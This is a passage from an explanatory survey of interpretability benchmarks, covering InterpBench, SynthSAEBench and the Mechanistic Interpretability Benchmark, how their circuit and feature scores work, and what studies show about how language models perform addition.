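InterpBench contains 86 small transformers. For 85 of them, Tracr compiled a program into a network, and strict training then produced a new network that follows the same program. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs, and the other 59 came from TracrBench, an existing collection. One program flags spam by looking for keywords, another removes repeated tokens, and many do simple arithmetic. The compiled networks usually have one or two attention heads per layer. The new ones have up to four, so that some heads can be left outside the circuit. The remaining network performs a simplified version of indirect object identification (IOI), the task of continuing a sentence with the right name. Its algorithm finds the repeated name, passes on its position, and raises the scores of all the other names.

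Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 main networks until every interchange intervention in a validation set gave the right result, both inside and outside the circuit. They then swapped one node at a time and counted how often the answer changed. In 15 of the 16 networks, swapping any node outside the circuit changed at most 4% of answers. In the network for counting x's, swapping one such node changed 9%. In networks trained without the strict loss, several nodes outside the circuit clearly affected the output. Most nodes inside the circuits had large effects, but in a network that copies its input, swapping one of the circuit's nodes never changed an answer.

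For comparison, they ran the same test on GPT-2 small, an ordinary language model in which other researchers had identified an IOI circuit by hand. Swapping a node in that circuit changed 2.8% of answers on average, and swapping a node outside it changed 0.9%. Some nodes outside the circuit mattered more than some inside it. Swapping the first layer's perceptron, which those researchers had not studied, changed 99.9% of answers. The built-in circuits therefore provide a far better ground truth than the GPT-2 circuit.

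The circuits are not perfect, and the evidence for them depends on the kind of intervention. Replacing the value of a single node outside the circuit with its average also had almost no effect. Replacing it with zero had large effects in some networks. In one that compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, zeroing the median outside node changed 75% of answers. Gupta and colleagues say this may mean that the circuits are "not entirely true", but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. If an outside node always outputs the same number, swapping in its value from another input changes nothing, but setting it to zero could still change the answer.

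They also replaced all the outside nodes with their averages at once. Accuracy then ranged from 63% to 100% on the 14 networks that choose between categories. The network for counting x's outputs a fraction between 0 and 1, and its accuracy fell to zero when answers had to be within 0.05 of the original output. With a tolerance of 0.25 its accuracy was 84%, but that is a wide margin for this range. This test closely resembles the usual measure of faithfulness, so a method that found exactly the intended circuit in this network could appear to have failed.

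One explanation, suggested by Gupta and colleagues, is that replacing many values together puts the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. Another is that the outside nodes jointly do part of the computation, which replacing one value at a time can't reveal. The published tests don't show which explanation is right.

Gupta and colleagues trained another network to count x's in the normal way, with no control over its mechanism, and compared its distribution of weights with those of the InterpBench and compiled networks. Their measure of distance is zero when two distributions are identical. The distance from the ordinary network was 0.16 for the InterpBench network and 6.87 for the compiled one. The InterpBench weights are much closer to ordinary ones, but this comparison covers only the sizes of the weights, not their arrangement. A circuit discovery method's behavior on ordinary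 networks was also closer to its behavior on InterpBench networks than on compiled ones. It is much harder to tell whether findings transfer to a large language model.

### Scoring circuits with AUROC

A circuit discovery method usually ranks the edges of a network, and the researcher decides how many to keep. AUROC scores the whole ranking without a cut-off. Suppose a network has six edges, with A and B inside the circuit, and a method ranks them A, C, B, D, E, F. There are eight ways to pair an edge inside the circuit with one outside it, and the method ranks the inside edge higher in every pair except B and C, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875.

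AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic". This curve plots the share of true edges kept against the share of false edges kept, first for the top edge, then for the top two, and so on. The top edge alone includes half of the true edges and none of the false ones. The top two include half of the true edges and a quarter of the false ones, and the top three include all of the true edges and a quarter of the false ones. The area under these steps is ¼ × ½ + ¾ × 1 = 0.875, the same number as before.

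A high AUROC can be misleading when few edges are in the circuit. In a network with 10 true edges and 1,000 false ones, suppose a method ranks 50 false edges first, followed by all 10 true ones. Each true edge ranks above 950 of the 1,000 false edges, so the AUROC is 0.95, but a circuit made from the top 50 edges would contain no true edges.

### Which methods found the circuits?

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on the 16 main networks. ACDC works backwards from the output, patching one edge at a time and discarding those that make little difference. Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of patching each edge, for all edges at once, from the network's gradients, which measure how the output responds to very small changes. EAP-IG refines this by averaging gradients at several points between the two inputs. Subnetwork probing learns which parts can be switched off without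 harming the output, and has separate versions for nodes and edges.

ACDC did best overall, but its results could not be statistically distinguished from EAP-IG's. Its lead over the edge version of subnetwork probing was statistically significant but very small. A randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen score from that method about 54% of the time, compared with 74% for the node version and 91% for plain edge attribution patching. Better ground truth let researchers detect a difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing that had not been clear in an earlier comparison, which relied mostly on circuits people had found by hand.

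However, how the networks were built may have affected this ranking. Gupta and colleagues found that the networks had very small gradients, possibly because they had trained the networks to perfect scores. This could explain why plain edge attribution patching and subnetwork probing, which both depend on gradients, did badly, although EAP-IG also uses gradients and did well. Some of ACDC's advantage might still disappear on networks trained differently, much as the Yale team's lead disappeared when DREAM's organisers changed the noise.

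The answer key also doesn't divide attention heads into parts. A head uses two sets of weights to compare positions and others to copy information, and strict training doesn't control how the computation is divided among them. So when a method reports one of these sets, the scoring counts it as finding the whole head.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) makes use of this freedom. It describes strict training of networks with two to six layers and two to eight heads per layer, so that networks with different architectures carry out the same compiled program. The shared algorithm is known, but each network can still implement a given step in its own way.

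### Fewer circuits than networks

Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, needed many different circuits to train a network to recognise circuits in other networks. They started with 84 InterpBench networks, excluding the IOI task, and found that 48 had exactly the same circuit as one of eight others. Another was defective, which left 35. The repetition probably arises because many of the programs apply a function to each number separately, such as squaring it or taking its sine, and Tracr can turn any such program into a single lookup table. A method can therefore find the perceptron that holds the table without revealing which function the table computes.

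Tan and colleagues also applied strict training to 30 other programs. They kept only eight of the networks, because 21 did not reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs and the remaining program took too long to compile. Strict training evidently does not work on every program, at least with the existing settings.

Tan and colleagues then trained their circuit recogniser on 25 networks with known answers and tested it on 16 others, after checking that no test network had the same circuit as a training network or a closely related program. Its median AUROC was 0.946. A method they adapted from another field, which is fitted separately to each network without using any known answers, reached 0.950. These scores are high, but the recogniser's training answers all came from the same construction process, so it may partly have learned to detect the traces that strict training leaves in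 a circuit, just as the classifiers in the cause-and-effect contest could learn the quirks of a simulator. Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to networks of this kind.

### Known features without a network

Each InterpBench network performs one small task, so it has too few features to test a sparse autoencoder (SAE) properly. Anders and Garriga-Alonso tried to fix this by training several circuits through the same perceptron, hoping that single neurons would serve unrelated tasks, as they often do in language models. They released the networks but did not have time to check whether this had happened.

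A simpler solution is to generate the internal vectors directly. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) defines 16,384 features, each a direction in a space of only 768 dimensions. That many directions cannot all be at right angles, so every feature overlaps slightly with many others. Researchers think language models pack features together in a similar way, which they call *superposition*.

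To make a vector, a program first decides which features are present, 34 on average. Common features appear in up to 40% of vectors and the rarest in about 0.05%. Two thirds of the features are arranged in trees. For example, "golden retriever" can appear only when "dog" does, and "dog" never appears with "bird". The program also makes some features tend to occur together. It then gives each feature that is present a strength, multiplies the feature's direction by that strength, and adds up the results.

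The SAE receives only the vectors, and researchers score it against the features used to build them. One score measures how closely each of the SAE's directions lines up with the true feature matched to it. Another, F1, treats each SAE feature as a detector for a true feature and combines false alarms and misses into one number. A detector that fires 100 times, is right 88 times and misses 12 cases has an F1 of 0.88.

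This is about the best average that any type of SAE achieved. The Matryoshka SAE, which is trained to rebuild each vector from small subsets of its features as well as from the full set, did best even though it was poor at rebuilding the vectors. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974, so the vectors contain enough information to detect the features much more accurately than the SAEs did.

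The matching pursuit SAE, by contrast, rebuilt the vectors better than any other type but was poor at finding the true features. It picks features one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before picking the next. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions, so that the features overlapped more, its reconstructions improved while its features got worse. It seemed to be using accidental overlaps between features to fit the vectors. In a real language model, where the true features aren't known, a researcher would have seen only the good reconstructions.

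Because the features here are directions by design, defenders of SAEs cannot explain poor results by saying that the model may not store concepts as directions, as they can with language models. However, these SAEs had only 4,096 features to describe 16,384 true ones, which encourages them to blend several true features into one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider this blending a fault that better SAEs should avoid, because an SAE for a language model is probably too small as well. This is reasonable, but it means that a score below 1 reflects the SAE's size as well as its design.

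The ranking of SAE types also depends on details of the test. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports results on the same benchmark with different settings and a slightly different measure of recovery, on which 1 is perfect. With up to 100 features active at once, a TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features, scored 0.825. A Matryoshka SAE scored only 0.375, the lowest of the four types, although it accounted for 84% of the variation in the vectors. Both studies find that good reconstruction does not imply good features, but they disagree about which SAE finds the features best. Each method therefore still needs to be tried with several settings, even when the true features are known.

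Synthetic vectors can also test the proxy scores that researchers use on language models, where nobody knows the true features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined six measures from the widely used SAEBench collection, three of which could be tried on synthetic vectors. Of the other three, one needs readable text and another needs a working language model to intervene on, because a synthetic vector has no output for a feature to influence.

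One of the tested measures, spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier trained on biased examples, such as a set in which all the doctors are men. The researcher deletes the SAE features most closely tied to gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the synthetic vectors and compared this score with how well each had recovered the true features. With many features deleted, the SAEs that had recovered the true features better tended to score lower.

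On a real language model, the same measure and a related one, targeted probe perturbation, also fell as SAEs received more training, which would imply that untrained SAEs are better. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both. The most reliable measure uses simple classifiers trained on an SAE's features across 113 datasets, but even it separated close variants of the same design poorly. Chanin trained four such variants three times each, changing only the random seed. On several of the standard measures, a different variant came first with each seed.

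## What does the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark measure?

Networks with built-in circuits are small, and few people care about the tasks they perform. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues presented in July 2025, mostly uses ordinary language models. Some of its authors had built InterpBench or developed interchange intervention training, so they knew how to make a network with a known mechanism. MIB includes one such network and four ordinary models whose true mechanisms nobody knows. Nearly every score in the benchmark is therefore either a proxy score or a test of somebody's hypothesis.

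The benchmark has two tracks. In the circuit localization track, entrants rank a network's nodes or edges by their importance to a task. In the causal variable track, they submit a featurizer and specify which of its coordinates hold a particular variable, such as the carry in addition.

### Tasks, models and hidden data

Both tracks use the same four tasks. Mueller and colleagues deliberately chose two that researchers had already studied heavily and two that they had studied less. The heavily studied tasks are indirect object identification (IOI) and adding or subtracting numbers of up to two digits. One of the less-studied tasks is multiple-choice questions whose answers are in the prompt. For example, the model is told that a box is brown and then asked its colour. The other is ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions from school exams. The mixture is sensible because a method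 developed on IOI may suit IOI better than other tasks. The causal variable track adds a fifth task, RAVEL, in which the model completes facts about cities, such as the continent Paris is on.

The ordinary models, from smallest to largest, are GPT-2 small (117 million weights), a small version of Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 (2 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), which covers a contest that used the benchmark, reports that the organisers focus on tasks that a model gets right at least 75% of the time.

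The benchmark pairs each test prompt with a second prompt, fixed in advance, which supplies the values for activation patching and interchange interventions. All methods are tested on the same pairs, so nobody can raise a score by choosing convenient ones. Entrants can download the public test set and use it as often as they like. To get a score on the private test set, they have to upload their circuits or featurizers. In the IOI task, the private sentences contain names and objects that are not in the public data.

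MIB's organisers withhold prompts, but for the ordinary models they have no correct circuit to compare entries against. Netflix, by contrast, withheld the true ratings that its entrants had to predict. Testing on the withheld prompts exposes a circuit that works only for familiar names, but a wrong circuit that works for every name would pass.

Some of the test sets are also small. The colour questions have 110 training examples and 50 in each test set, so an accuracy of 80% on one test set has a standard error of nearly six percentage points.

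### Two scores for a circuit

According to Arad and colleagues, the organisers build nine circuits from the importance scores that a method gives the edges. The circuits keep at most 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the network, and the organisers measure the faithfulness of each one.

Some methods rank whole nodes, so the benchmark measures the size of every circuit in edges. It counts a node as all of its outgoing edges, and part of a node as the same fraction of those edges. A node with 40 outgoing edges adds 40 to the size of a circuit, or 10 if the circuit includes only a quarter of its neurons. If a method can only select whole nodes, the size of its circuit may therefore include edges the circuit doesn't need.

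Faithfulness is the ratio defined earlier. In its main results, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark ablates a component by giving it the value it takes on the second prompt. Suppose the right answer is Anna for the original prompt and Paul for the second, and the full network gives the right name a lead of 5 in both cases. Ablating every component makes the network behave as though it were reading the second prompt, so Anna's lead is −5. A circuit that gives Anna a lead of 3 then has a faithfulness of (3 + 5)/(5 + 5) = 0.8.

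A circuit that gives Anna a lead of 7 has a faithfulness of 1.2. This can happen because some components of a network reduce the right answer's lead, so a circuit without them gives Anna a larger lead than the full network does.

The organisers plot faithfulness against circuit size and compute two scores from the curve. The *integrated circuit performance ratio* (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The *integrated circuit-model distance* (CMD) is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1, and 0 is best. Here is an invented example with only four sizes.

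| Share of the network kept | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's lead | −5 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Faithfulness | 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Distance from 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The trapezoidal rule estimates an area by taking each stretch between two sizes, averaging the values at its ends, and multiplying by its width:

CPR = 0.1 × (0 + 0.8)/2 + 0.4 × (0.8 + 1.2)/2 + 0.5 × (1.2 + 1)/2 = 0.04 + 0.40 + 0.55 = 0.99

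CMD = 0.1 × (1 + 0.2)/2 + 0.4 × (0.2 + 0.2)/2 + 0.5 × (0.2 + 0)/2 = 0.06 + 0.08 + 0.05 = 0.19

The circuit's CPR is 0.99 because its overshoot at one size made up for its shortfall at another, not because it agreed almost perfectly with the network. Another method with a faithfulness of exactly 1 at sizes 0.1, 0.5 and 1 would have a CPR of 0.95 and a CMD of 0.05, so it would rank lower on CPR but much higher on CMD.

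Mueller and colleagues use two scores because researchers mean two different things by "circuit". CPR suits researchers who want the part of the network that makes it good at the task. CMD, which is closer to the purpose of mechanistic interpretability, suits those who want the smallest part that reproduces the network's behaviour, including its failures.

Overshoot can be very large. On the IOI task in Gemma, EAP-IG-inputs has a CPR of 3.20, which means its circuits have an average faithfulness of about 3.2, but it also has a CMD of 0.04. The two scores must come from different circuits, because an average faithfulness of 3.2 would put CMD at 2.2 or more. Presumably the organisers build one set of circuits from the edges that help the right answer and the other from the edges with the largest effects in either direction. If so, a method with excellent results on both scores has produced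 two different accounts of the network.

Both areas also depend mostly on large circuits, because the six smallest sizes, up to 5% of the network, cover only a twentieth of the horizontal axis. A method whose circuits did nothing up to 1% of the network and were perfect from 2% onwards would have a CMD of about 0.015, which is as good as nearly any result on the leaderboard. But 1% of a language model's edges may be more than anyone can study one by one, so the circuits a person could hope to understand barely affect the score. A method whose circuits do nothing until they include the whole network would have a CMD of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and random rankings do score between 0.68 and 0.75.

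### The one known circuit

Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the lower and upper limits of faithfulness are unclear. They therefore added a fifth model to the circuit track, the InterpBench network, which was trained to perform a simplified IOI task with a known circuit. Because this circuit is known, they can score a method's ranking of the edges by AUROC. The InterpBench column is the only one of the twelve in the main results that compares the methods' answers with a correct answer.

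Most of the methods are forms of patching. *Exact edge patching* replaces the value passing along one edge with its value on the second prompt, runs the network, and records how much the output changes. It needs a separate run for every edge, which is very slow on a large model. The results include it only for the smaller models.

*Edge attribution patching* (EAP) avoids this by multiplying each edge's change in value by the gradient, or slope, of the output. Suppose the output is the square of an edge's value, which is 3 on the original prompt and 1 on the second. Exact patching lowers the output from 9 to 1, a change of −8. EAP multiplies the change in value, −2, by the slope at 3, which is 6, to estimate a change of −12.

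EAP-IG uses an average slope instead. In this example, the slopes at 3, 2 and 1 are 6, 4 and 2, which average 4, so the estimate is −2 × 4 = −8, which is exact. EAP-IG-inputs gets the intermediate points by blending the two prompts' input vectors and running the network on the blends. EAP-IG-activations blends the internal values directly.

Plain EAP can also use other replacement values. Mean ablation uses an average over many prompts, and optimal ablation uses a constant chosen to reduce performance as little as possible. UGS learns which edges it can switch off. The information flow routes method measures how much each edge contributes to the vector it feeds into, without intervening on the model. Node attribution patching is EAP applied to whole nodes.

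These results come from a poster by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues. The last three columns give CMD, so lower is better there.

| Method | Known circuit (AUROC) | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen, IOI | Qwen, colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| EAP, optimal ablation | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| UGS | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
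| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Node attribution patching, with IG | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Node attribution patching | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that attribution patching with integrated gradients (IG) is generally best. EAP-IG-inputs is the strongest candidate on the ordinary models, with the lowest average CMD across all eleven columns and usually one of the highest CPRs. On the known circuit it scores 0.71, slightly below plain EAP and further below EAP with mean ablation.

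They also conclude that values from a second prompt make better replacements than averages or optimal constants. The proxy scores strongly support this, but on the known circuit plain EAP does better with either alternative. Information flow routes ties with EAP-IG-inputs on the known circuit, but its CMD on the IOI task in Llama is 0.83, worse than random. Exact edge patching has the best CMD on GPT-2 but the worst AUROC on the known circuit, well below a random ranking.

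The two kinds of score partly agree. Edge-based methods do better than node-based ones on both, and EAP-IG-activations, which came first on the known circuit, did well on most of the ordinary models. Across the ten real methods, the rank correlation between AUROC and CMD is about 0.65 for Qwen on the IOI task and 0.55 on the colour questions. For GPT-2 it is almost zero, mainly because of exact edge patching. CMD seems to identify most of the bad methods, but it doesn't reliably rank the good ones.

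Some of the disagreement is probably noise, because only one network has a known circuit. Random rankings should average 0.5, but the one tested here scored 0.44. If chance can move a score by 0.06, the 0.02 gap between EAP and EAP-IG-inputs is not evidence that either method is better. When Gupta and colleagues compared methods on 16 InterpBench networks, EAP-IG did far better than plain EAP, so this column may be unrepresentative.

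Noise is a less likely explanation for exact edge patching's low score. The very small gradients of InterpBench networks could hurt other methods, but exact patching uses no gradients and still came last. Its score of 0.28 also suggests that the measurements contained information about the circuit but put the edges in the wrong order, since reversing the ranking would give 0.72. Patching many of the true edges may have raised the right answer's score, which may have put those edges at the bottom of the ranking. Another possibility is that some true edges have no effect when patched alone. In one InterpBench network, swapping a node inside the circuit never changed an answer, so a method that measured this correctly would rank the node last and lose points for it.

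If the known circuit is typical, the proxy scores often reward the wrong methods. If it is unusual, we can learn little about the methods from its column. We can't tell which is true from one network, but the organisers could find out fairly easily, because InterpBench contains 85 other networks with known circuits.

### Two scores for a causal variable

In the causal variable track, entrants choose where in the network to intervene. The score is interchange intervention accuracy. The organisers report the average over layers and sets of prompt pairs, as well as the result for the best layer.

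For multiple-choice questions, the proposed algorithm computes two variables, first the position of the right option in the list and then the letter at that position. Suppose the original prompt labels its options A, B, C and D, while a second prompt labels them P, Q, R and S and has the right answer in second place. Swapping the position from the second prompt into the network's run on the original should make it answer B, while swapping in the letter should make it answer Q. A method therefore has to separate the two variables to get credit for either.

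*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) uses the proposed algorithm to find the right coordinates. It starts with an arbitrary rotation of the network's internal vector, swaps a few of the rotated coordinates between two prompts, and compares the network's answer with the algorithm's. It then adjusts the rotation to bring the answers closer together, and repeats this over many pairs. If two neurons held the carry as their sum, DAS could find the direction that represents that sum.

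Three simpler methods keep the coordinates fixed and learn only which ones to swap. They use the raw dimensions of the vector, its principal components (the directions in which it varies most), or the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). A final baseline swaps the whole vector. The figures below, from Arad and colleagues, are percentages, with the best layer in brackets.

| Variable and model | DAS | Raw dimensions | Principal components | SAE features | Whole vector |
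|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer letter, Gemma | 95 (97) | 84 (99) | 57 (96) | 73 (90) | 61 (100) |
| Answer position, Gemma | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 52 (81) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
| Answer position, Llama | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| City's continent, Gemma | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 63 (70) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
| City's country, Llama | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
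| Carry, Gemma | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |
| Carry, Llama | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

The answer-position results are for the colour questions. DAS has the highest average in every row except the carry in Gemma, partly because it trains on nearly the same quantity that the benchmark scores. But the test pairs were not used in training, and DAS still gets the answer position right 93% of the time in one of Gemma's layers, so something in that layer probably behaves like a position.

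More surprisingly, SAE features did worse on average than the network's own dimensions in every row of the table. The comparison is fair because the middle three methods learn what to swap in the same way and differ only in their coordinates. Mueller and colleagues mention one exception, the continent variable in Gemma, where SAE features lead by 72% to 71% in the best layer. They also found that SAEs sometimes performed close to the best method and sometimes close to the worst.

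This is evidence against using SAEs when a researcher already knows which variable to look for. A researcher who doesn't know can't use DAS, which requires a proposed algorithm. SAEs are supposed to be useful in that situation, but the track doesn't test it.

The best-layer scores also need careful interpretation. In both Gemma and Llama, swapping the whole vector in the best layer produces the predicted answer letter 100% of the time. A network has usually computed its answer by the last layers, so copying the whole vector there copies the answer too. No featurizer can beat this score, and a perfect score in those layers shows only where the answer ends up.

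Nobody built variables into the ordinary models, and the InterpBench network is only in the circuit track. The algorithms in the causal variable track are therefore hypotheses about the models, and the most doubtful is the addition algorithm that uses a carry.

### Does a language model carry the one?

In Gemma, DAS found the carry on 31% of swaps, compared with 29% for swapping the whole vector. In the best layer, both scored 35%, and no method did better than 44%. In Llama, DAS scored 54% and swapping the whole vector scored 35%, both still far below the results for the answer position. The scores may be low because these models have no carry variable.

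A network can add correctly without representing a carry. For 17 + 25, one part of the network might favour answers in the low forties because the inputs are roughly 20 and 25. Another might favour answers ending in 2 because the inputs end in 7 and 5. Only 42 satisfies both. *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) summarises work by Lindsey and colleagues that found two such pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one estimating the rough size of the answer and the other its last digit.

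Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found a messier mechanism for arithmetic in Llama 3 8B, a close relative of the Llama model in MIB. Four of the researchers, including Mueller, later worked on MIB. The team used activation patching to find the components that matter for arithmetic, then narrowed these down to about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers. Many of the neurons followed simple rules. One was active for subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180, so it contributed slightly to the right answer for 226 − 68, which is 158. Others responded to properties such as whether the first number was even.

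A computer program then compared each neuron's activity with a list of such rules and matched 91% of the neurons to at least one. To check that the rules mattered, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. It didn't fall further partly because several unrelated rules supported each answer. The researchers call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics" and also found it in three other models.

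They also point out weaknesses in this account. People wrote the list of rules, so the program could find only rules that people had thought of. The four models also treat each number up to some limit (1,000 for Llama) as a single token. A person has to separate the digits before carrying in addition, and models that receive digits one at a time might learn to add differently.

Gemma 2 does receive digits one at a time, but the evidence that it uses a general method is no better. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) describes a study of the same 2-billion-weight version that MIB uses, on numbers of up to nine digits. It concludes that the model did not learn general rules for addition, although the study began by assuming that a model that performs well would. That conclusion fits Gemma's very low scores for the carry.

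Other evidence suggests that language models do work digit by digit. Baeumel and colleagues looked for groups of neurons that respond to the digits in one column and tested them with swaps. They gave a model 347 + 231 (578) and replaced the values of the units neurons with those from 261 + 512 (773). If the model handles each column separately, only the last digit should change, giving 573. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps in addition problems changed only the intended digit 51% of the time for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds.

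These effects are real, but the groups were very large and the swaps often failed. The main experiments also left out every sum with a carry, to keep the columns from interacting. They show some separation between columns, which column addition requires, but not how one column affects the next. The researchers concluded from a smaller experiment on sums with carries that the same mechanisms were at work.

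A model might also predict carries by a shortcut. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) argues that because language models write the first digit first, they predict each carry from only the next column to the right. For 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so the shortcut predicts no carry and gives 3 as the first digit. But the units add up to 12, which raises the tens to 10 and makes the answer 402. On MIB's two-digit sums, the shortcut nearly always works because the tens digit depends only on the column next to it. A network that used the shortcut would have something very like a carry variable but would make mistakes on longer numbers.

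The most detailed account suggests that the carry exists but not as a simple yes or no. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, gave the model Qwen3-4B 10,000 problems, each adding three ten-digit numbers. They found that its internal vectors varied smoothly with what they call the *carry potential*, the exact amount that the columns to the right contribute. For the hundreds column of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11, so the potential is

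14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51.

Rounding the potential down gives the true carry, 1. Wen and colleagues propose that the network holds a slightly noisy version of the potential. A little noise doesn't change the carry when the potential is 1.51, but it can easily push a potential of 0.98 past 1 and make the digit too high by one.

A network like this could do badly on MIB's test even though it carries. The potential for the tens column is 1.2 in 17 + 25 and 0.7 in 30 + 47. According to the algorithm, copying the second value into the first sum should remove the carry and give 32. But 1.2 and 0.7 also contain the last digits of the two answers. If the network reads the last digit from the same place, the swap gives 37, which the benchmark counts as a failure. This is tentative, because the experiments involved a different model and much longer sums, and most of the evidence concerns what researchers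 can decode from the network's final layer. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), a study of addition in another version of Llama 3, also warns that information researchers can read out of a network may play no part in its computation.

The mistakes of larger models also look like failed carries. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) examined long additions by three leading models of 2025. Some errors came from shifting one number sideways, which misaligned the columns. Others came in borderline cases, where the model carried when a column added up to 9 or failed to carry when it added up to 10. Together these made up 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The borderline mistakes largely fitted a simple statistical model in which each borderline case goes wrong independently with probability *p*, so a sum with *n* such cases comes out right with probability (1 −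 *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 2% and there are 20 borderline cases, that probability is 67%.

A noisy carry potential would produce such errors. They are hard to reconcile with a clean yes-or-no carry, which should be at least as reliable at 10 as at 15. But this evidence comes only from the models' answers, and several mechanisms could produce the same errors.

These studies make it unlikely that Gemma or Llama contains the carry exactly as children learn it, and fairly likely that Llama contains something related. The 54% for DAS in Llama may therefore be close to the best score a sound method could get, or a better method might reach 80%. The benchmark can't distinguish these cases, because nobody knows what score a perfect method would get. Adding a network trained to carry, with the variable in a known place, could help explain the low scores. If DAS found the carry there but not in Gemma, its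 low score in Gemma would be evidence about Gemma, while missing it in both would show a fault in DAS.

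## Have methods improved since researchers began to compete?

Scores on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) have risen since 2025, and by one measure the leading method scores almost three times as high as the runner-up. It is much less clear that methods now find mechanisms more accurately, because nearly all the new scores come from ordinary models whose circuits nobody knows.

### Two puzzles from 2023

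Contests with a secret answer began on a much smaller scale. In February 2023 Stephen Casper, who later ran the trojan contest, trained two small networks on secret labelling rules and challenged other researchers to work out the rules from the networks. Casper argued in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* (2023) that researchers, who usually pick the networks they study, tend to pick ones that suit their methods. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both puzzles, spending about 24 working hours on each.

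The first network sorted pictures of handwritten digits into two classes. Casper's rule labelled a picture 1 if it was very similar to or very different from one particular picture of the digit 1, and 0 otherwise. In *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023) found that 48 of the 200 neurons in one layer responded to pictures resembling that digit, and 31 responded to pictures resembling its negative. The other 121 did nothing useful. Their version of the rule agreed with the network on 96.2% of pictures. When they replaced each neuron's value with its value on another picture that, by their account, should affect it in the same way, the network kept its answer about 93% of the time.

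Casper considered this a clear win, but regretted publishing the picture of the 1 as a hint. One person had used it to find the rule by experimenting with the network, without any mechanistic interpretability.

The second network was a small transformer that took two numbers from 0 to 112 and answered 0 or 1. Casper's rule combined inequalities, square roots and remainders. The transformer gave the right answer for 98.6% of pairs, but Heimersheim and Hobbhahn concluded that it had never learned the rule and had mostly memorised the pattern of answers. In their account, the network applies two tests, each of which adds a stored number for the first input to a stored number for the second and checks whether the total passes a threshold. It answers 1 if both totals pass. This procedure matches the network's answers on 91.5% of pairs.

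Casper accepted this as a solution "with an asterisk", because it explained the network without recovering the rule. That seems fair, since training a network on labels generated by a rule does not ensure that the network implements the rule. This is why InterpBench had to use interchange interventions. Casper concluded, more gloomily, that researchers should not expect to find neat algorithms inside networks if networks often fill in answers from nearby examples instead of learning programs.

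The solution also did not explain why the transformer made its mistakes mainly near curved boundaries in the pattern. Another analysis, *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*, described the same network rather differently, and the challenge had no score that could decide between the two accounts.

Casper wanted later contests to use realistic networks, arguing that toy problems had helped make the field unproductive. A reader replied that toy problems need few resources, let more people take part, and isolate one difficulty at a time. MIB later used mostly realistic networks.

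### The 2025 contest

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, ran a shared task on MIB in 2025. Arad and colleagues report that four teams entered ten methods, eight in the circuit track and two in the causal variable track. By comparison, DREAM3, also a small contest, had 29 teams. Eight of the nine people on the causal variable team also belonged to one of the circuit teams, and another circuit team included two of the contest's organisers.

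In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, one circuit team (Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combined existing methods. They averaged each edge's scores from three versions of edge attribution patching (EAP). They also used one version's scores as the starting point for edge pruning, a slower method that learns which edges to remove. Their best entry averaged all four sets of scores. Averaging probably helps because different methods make different mistakes, as it did when DREAM5's organisers combined all the teams' gene networks.

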